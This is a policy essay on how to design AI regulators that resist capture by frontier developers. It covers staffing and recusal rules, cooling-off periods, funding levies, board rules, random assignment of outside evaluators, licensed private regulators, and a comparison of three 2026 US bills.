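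Some people have moved between AI developers and oversight bodies, in both directions. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of leniency. Nobody outside government could currently test for leniency as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patent examiners, because there are too few developers and too many results are confidential.

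### How companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would amount to capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried most about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Experts who named it (of 17) |
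|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned each channel, not measures of how much influence passes through it. Experts can easily see a lobbying campaign, but only the people involved may know that an official went easy on a future employer. The interviews took place before the changes of 2026, and experts in other countries might give different answers.

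Even so, the answers suggest that rules about careers address only part of the problem. The revolving door is not among the six channels the experts named most often. A company that persuades legislators to worry about Chinese competition instead of accidents can shape an oversight body's tasks before the body hires anyone. Academic capture could weaken the EU's scientific panel even if every member followed the conflict-of-interest rules, because developers might have influenced which questions researchers study and which data they can use.

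Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding AI research independently, strengthening transparency and ethics rules, and giving civil society more access to policymaking. More expertise inside government would help most against information management, since officials who can run their own tests have less need to accept a company's account. The UK institute has gone furthest in building this expertise, but a developer can still decide which unreleased models it can test.

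## How should an AI regulator that depends on industry expertise be designed?

An AI regulator should hire from industry without taking most of its specialists from one company. It should also choose and pay anyone who checks a developer on its behalf, and have other people repeat some of the checks. The evidence is strongest for these rules about checks, although it comes from pollution audits in India. The evidence for long terms of office, recusal and cooling-off periods is weaker, and there is hardly any on how to structure the board. Nobody has tested these rules on a regulator of frontier developers, so a government should make them easy to revise and keep records that would show whether they work.

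### Terms of office

It is reasonable to give the regulator's head a single fixed term of six or seven years, with removal only for cause. Competition authorities with more legal independence earn somewhat better ratings, and more independent bank supervisors oversee banks with slightly fewer bad loans. Independence matters for AI too, because a government may want a national company's model released quickly or may be in a dispute with its developer. But these studies concern independence from politicians rather than from industry, and a long term would also protect a head captured by industry. The law should therefore list undisclosed ties to a developer among the grounds for dismissal.

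Technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a head who came from a developer may know little about current models by the fifth year. A shorter term would keep that knowledge fresher, but it would also make the head think about the next job sooner. It is probably better to keep the head's term long and bring in new technical knowledge through the staff.

### Money

Most of the evidence on funding comes from individual cases, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision's competition for fee-paying banks. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that regulators short of money and staff come to depend on the firms they oversee. This is plausible for AI, where testing also needs expensive computing power.

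A legislature could set the regulator's budget several years ahead and fund it through a compulsory levy on developers. Neither a minister nor a company could then easily cut the budget after an unwelcome finding. The levy should depend on a developer's size, because a charge for each approved model would reward the regulator for approving more models.

In June 2026, US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft law that would have given the US testing centre a legal basis and far more money. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Trahan's office, describes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, extra income from fees, and permission to pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. The office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) put the centre's existing appropriation at $15 million. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads,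 60 specialists would cost $24 million, which is more than the existing appropriation but less than a quarter of the proposed budget.

The draft would also have let the centre charge fees to the private organisations it licensed to check developers. If four organisations each paid a quarter of those fees, closing a bad one would cost the centre a quarter of that income. A levy on developers alone would avoid this problem.

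### The board

Nobody who works for a developer or owns shares in one should sit on the board. This is the best-supported rule about boards, since the dentists who controlled North Carolina's dental board used the board to remove their competitors. Share ownership matters especially in AI because developers pay many employees partly in shares that may be hard to sell while the company is private. A board member who kept those shares would gain personally from a lenient decision.

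The case against appointing former industry employees is weaker. Countries deregulated finance faster under central bank governors who had worked in the industry, but governments may have picked those governors to deregulate. A five-member board could give one or two seats to people who recently worked for AI developers and fill the rest from universities, security research and other regulators. If there are two, they should come from different companies, because otherwise a case involving one company could require both to withdraw.

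Where developers may release a model unless the board objects, the law could let any two of five members pause the release and require a majority to extend the pause. A developer could then no longer prevent an investigation by winning over three members. The initial pause would have to be short, because two members with a grudge could use it to delay a harmless model. No study has tested such a rule.

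### Hiring and recusal

Hiring from developers and keeping recruits away from their old employers looks like an easy compromise, but its success depends on the numbers. Suppose a regulator has 60 specialists, of whom 40 came from five developers and 20 came from elsewhere. It bars each specialist from matters involving a former employer. The number who can examine a given developer is then

60 − n,

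where n is the number of specialists who used to work there.

| Where the 40 came from | What recusal covers | Who can examine a developer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from each of the five | The former employer | 52 for any of the five |
| 30 from one, 10 from the other four | The former employer | 30 for the main source of recruits, at least 50 for each of the others |
| Any mix | The former employer and its rivals | 20 for any of the five |

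Thirty people may well be enough to examine one company, but concentrated hiring also affects the other four. Suppose the regulator examines all five at once, with 12 people on each team. The 30 specialists hired from the company that supplies the most recruits cannot examine it, so they all work on its rivals. They make up 30 of the 48 people on those four teams, or nearly two-thirds. One company's former employees would largely decide what counts as safe enough for its competitors, even though everyone had obeyed the recusal rule.

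With equal hiring, each team of 12 could include two people from each of the other four developers and four from outside the industry. A regulator should therefore limit how many of its specialists come from any one company. A limit of one quarter would keep n to at most 15 and leave at least 45 people free to examine any developer. The regulator would sometimes have to reject the better candidate, particularly if the largest developer employs most of the people with a rare skill.

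The limit also needs to apply within each specialty. If eight of the regulator's ten experts on biological risk came from one company, only two could examine that company's work on the subject, however many cybersecurity experts were available.

A narrower recusal rule seems better than one that extends to a former employer's rivals, provided that someone from outside the industry must approve each team's conclusions. The wider rule could help if a specialist wants a rival to fail or shares assumptions common to the whole industry. But it would leave the regulator with four people for each developer instead of 12, and the regulator would be paying 40 specialists who could not examine any of the five. The 20 outsiders would be enough to approve the teams' conclusions, and the regulator could enlarge the group by training graduates and recruiting from security agencies.

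SEC accountants have been lenient towards their old firms' clients, which is a reason for recusal rules to cover indirect ties as well as former employers. In AI, a comparable tie might be having worked for a cloud computing company that owns a large stake in a developer. Frequent moves between developers also increase the number of recusals. If each of the 40 had worked for two of the five developers, spread evenly, each developer would have 16 former employees at the regulator, leaving 44 people who could examine it.

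A time limit on broad recusal keeps more specialists available. Suppose each of the 40 stays for five years and they arrive at an even pace. If recusal lasted two years, 16 of them would be recused at any time, so 44 specialists could examine any developer even if recusal extended to rivals. If it lasted four years, 32 would be recused and 28 specialists would remain. The SEC accountants' leniency faded over several years, which supports the longer period for a former employer and perhaps a shorter one for its rivals.

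### Leaving for industry

A long ban on technical staff working for any developer after they leave the regulator would probably do more harm than good. Cooling-off periods have had little proven effect on regulation, and they seem to deter some skilled people from joining. Because there are only five developers, a ban covering all of them would rule out most comparable industry jobs while specialists' skills went out of date. A paid ban of a year or two is easier to justify for the head and board members, who have more power and fewer technical skills to lose.

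Technical staff still need some restrictions, because US patent examiners granted more applications to the law firms that later hired them. A specialist should immediately report any job discussion with a developer and stop working on that developer's models. Von Knebel mentions evidence that commissioners who later joined an industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. If the same happens at AI regulators, a rule that takes effect only when someone resigns would come too late to prevent it.

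The regulator could also repeat a sample of the evaluations that departing specialists completed in their last year. With 10% turnover, six of the 60 specialists would leave each year. If each had completed ten evaluations, repeating one in five would add 12 evaluations a year. This should discourage favours without preventing anyone from taking a job. It would also produce the kind of data that researchers used to detect favouritism at the patent office.

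The regulator should bar former staff from representing developers before it for at least a year, which places little burden on technical staff. The ban should also cover advice behind the scenes, since a former evaluator could otherwise tell a developer which tests the regulator runs and how to pass them. This risk is greater in AI than in most industries because a developer could train a model to do well on a known test. The regulator should therefore also change its tests regularly.

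### Outside experts

The Gujarat experiment is the best guide to using outside experts. An AI regulator should copy its random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, because the experiment could not separate their effects.

Today's arrangements for evaluating AI are closer to the old system in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The clearinghouse could also assign evaluators to companies.

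Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where there were hundreds of factories. If only four organisations can evaluate frontier models and two of them have ties to a given developer, only two remain to choose from. Repeating the work is also harder, because evaluators may disagree in good faith about what a model's behaviour means. The regulator could have a second team repeat the tests and judge separately whether the first team's conclusions were reasonable.

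Advisory panels cost less, but their members should be chosen as carefully as a board's. Von Knebel describes an expert group that advised the EU on AI ethics with only four ethicists among its 52 members. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. The example is a good reason to limit industry seats and let members publish dissenting opinions, though it does not prove that industry caused the change.

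### Publishing what the regulator finds

There is little direct evidence that a regulator reduces capture by publishing its conclusions. The main advantage of publication is that it makes favours and political interference easier for outsiders to notice. The regulator should see everything a developer has, publish its conclusions by a fixed date and keep dangerous technical details in a confidential annex. It should also make the final decision about redactions.

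With so few firms, omitting company names from published results would not conceal which one had failed. If a report said that one of five developers had failed a test, journalists would ask all five, and the four that had passed would readily say so. The law should specify in advance which results the regulator publishes with company names, so that officials don't have to decide under pressure from one company.

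Regulators should also explain how the industry's comments affected their rules. Von Knebel cites Peru's communications and energy regulators, which publish a table listing the comments they received and why they accepted or rejected each one. Readers can see whether most of the accepted comments came from the companies. A high share would be a reason to look more closely but not proof of capture, because developers may make the best technical points.

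### A public regulator with its own experts

A public regulator with legal powers can employ the people who test models and act on their results. This avoids relying on an auditor who needs to please a client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

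Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who works for Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and that the public sector is unlikely to build the tools needed to monitor AI. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to test every frontier model is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools.

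The small number of companies makes this objection less serious than it would be in an industry with thousands. A regulator can check the developers' most important claims without matching their whole workforce, and the UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit technical experts if it pays well. But a regulator would be only partly independent if it checked models with tools the developers supplied, so it needs money to build its own.

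### An institute inside a ministry

A government can set up an institute inside a ministry quickly, often without a new law. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. The UK institute was also better able to hire than many independent regulators.

But a minister can redirect the institute just as quickly, as the changes at the US centre in 2026 showed. The institute also depends on developers' consent, which they can withdraw after a bad result. Defenders can reply that a statute could set the institute's tasks, guarantee its access and require it to publish, while leaving it inside the ministry. That would solve part of the problem, but it would also make the institute much more like a regulator, and companies might then be less open with it.

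A country could also keep the institute and create a separate regulator that uses its results. The research on shared bank supervision gives this idea some support. But dividing scarce specialists between two bodies would be a drawback, so the institute should probably do most of the testing and the regulator should repeat a sample of the tests.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", an idea they first published in 2019. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or accidents. They would license private regulators that could achieve those outcomes and require companies to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find better methods, such as automatically sampling a bank's transactions. Hadfield and Clark argue that this would keep the choice of goals with elected governments, whereas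 leaving technical standards to industry bodies also lets those bodies make decisions about values. They accept that the approach will not suit every case.

Another version makes participation voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by a private body that the government had authorised. In return, the law would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Ball considers a single central regulator impractical and politically risky, and wants several private bodies to try different approaches. He was a fellow at Fathom, whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, has since called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

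Voluntary certification limits how strict a private body can be. Suppose a developer expects misuse claims to cost it $200 million a year, and certification would remove $180 million of that. The developer will accept requirements that cost $50 million. If the certifier then asks for a delay that costs another $150 million, the total of $200 million exceeds the benefit and the developer will leave. The limit depends on how much developers expect lawsuits to cost them, which may have little to do with how dangerous their models are. People harmed by misuse would also lose part of their ability to sue.

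Compulsory participation removes that limit, but private regulators would still need clients. If four of them served five developers, each would have 1.25 clients on average, and an average firm that lost one client would lose 80% of its business. Few organisations could easily deliver bad news under those conditions. To address this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators and enforce rules to protect their integrity. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

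Government audits of private regulators can work well where failures are common, because a regulator that let too many fraudulent transactions through would soon have a visibly bad record. Audits work less well for catastrophes, which are rare. If a lax regulator doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from about 90% to 82%. The government would most likely see no difference until a catastrophe had happened.

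For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge private regulators by repeating their tests, so it would need its own experts. If 60 people did the private testing and the government repeated a fifth of it, the government would need about 12 testers. Licensing private regulators can reduce the number of specialists the government needs, but it would still need some. Licensing looks more promising for overseeing the many companies that use AI in hiring or lending than for overseeing five frontier developers.

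### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
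| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised House bill | New Senate bill | House discussion draft |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
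| Main capture risk | Private checkers depend on a few clients | Officials grant repeated approvals to the same firms | Evaluators grow close to their hosts |

Three sponsors from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

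The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has some good protections against lenient verifiers. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report its funding sources. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out not to control catastrophic risk acceptably, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to report the problems they find. State attorneys general can also ask to receive reports, so a federal official could not easily suppress one.

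Other parts of the bill are weaker. A separate yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but the developer hires the auditor and is allowed to pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the auditor still has an incentive to keep the developer as a client. The bill also lets the regulator's head raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which developers it covers. There are fair reasons to raise them, such as inflation, but a lenient official could also use this power to exempt companies. And if a developer learned to build dangerous models cheaply, even a strict official could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

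The bill's standard for verifiers, that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, also leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 400, the expected damage is $12.5 billion and it fails. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so a verifier who shared the industry's optimism could approve the model in good faith.

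Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a model's release, so delay or indecision would keep the model off the market. That is safer than a system in which the regulator must act to stop a release, but it also gives developers a strong reason to influence whoever approves their models. Patent examiners, whose work also involves repeated approvals for the same firms, favoured future employers. The regulator should therefore have different people judge the tests and grant approval, and it should publish the reasons for each decision.

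Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its testing method is also the best, judging by the evidence about borrowed experts, because developers would not choose the evaluators or threaten to replace them. The bill would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before release, and would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. But evaluators who work inside a company could become as deferential as some of the New York Federal Reserve's bank examiners reportedly did. Moving evaluators between companies and having a second team review their work should help, although there isn't strong evidence for either.

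Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. A new regulator does need time to hire, since recruiting 60 specialists in 18 months means finding more than three a month. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, before most of the other rules applied. A secretary could use these powers to protect the public or to punish a company the president disliked. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, promises due process. Requiring a written technical finding before each order, with quick review by a court, would make that promise easier to enforce.

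Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the developers choose and pay those auditors, the arrangement will start with the main faults of Gujarat's old system. Central assignment and payment would be easier to introduce now than after the auditors come to depend on their clients.

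Developers also try to shape these laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company's proposal is evidence of capture only if lawmakers adopt it at the public's expense. The episode suggests that publishing companies' drafts is useful, because the criticism began only after the leak.

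### When the law cannot restrict dismissal

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, none of the three bills could reliably protect the regulator's head from dismissal without cause. Under the July FRONTIER text, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary to run the new system, so the head would answer to a politician whom the president can also dismiss. Congress can still make a dismissal less useful to anyone who wants to hide a result. It could require the regulator to send each finding to Congress and to state attorneys general on a fixed date, whoever is in charge. It could also make a senior career official the acting head whenever the post is vacant, and limit how long that arrangement can last.

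Protecting technical staff may be more valuable than protecting the agency's head, because the staff know what the tests found. Ordinary civil service protections may survive the ruling. The law could also give evaluators a right to record disagreement in the published report, and protect them if they tell Congress that someone has altered their findings.

States have more freedom, because the ruling rests on the president's powers under the federal Constitution. New York, for example, could give the head of its AI office a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause, if its own constitution allowed it. A developer with influence in the White House would then still face a regulator the president could not dismiss. Few states could hire 60 specialists, but several could share the cost of one testing team and use its results to make their own decisions.
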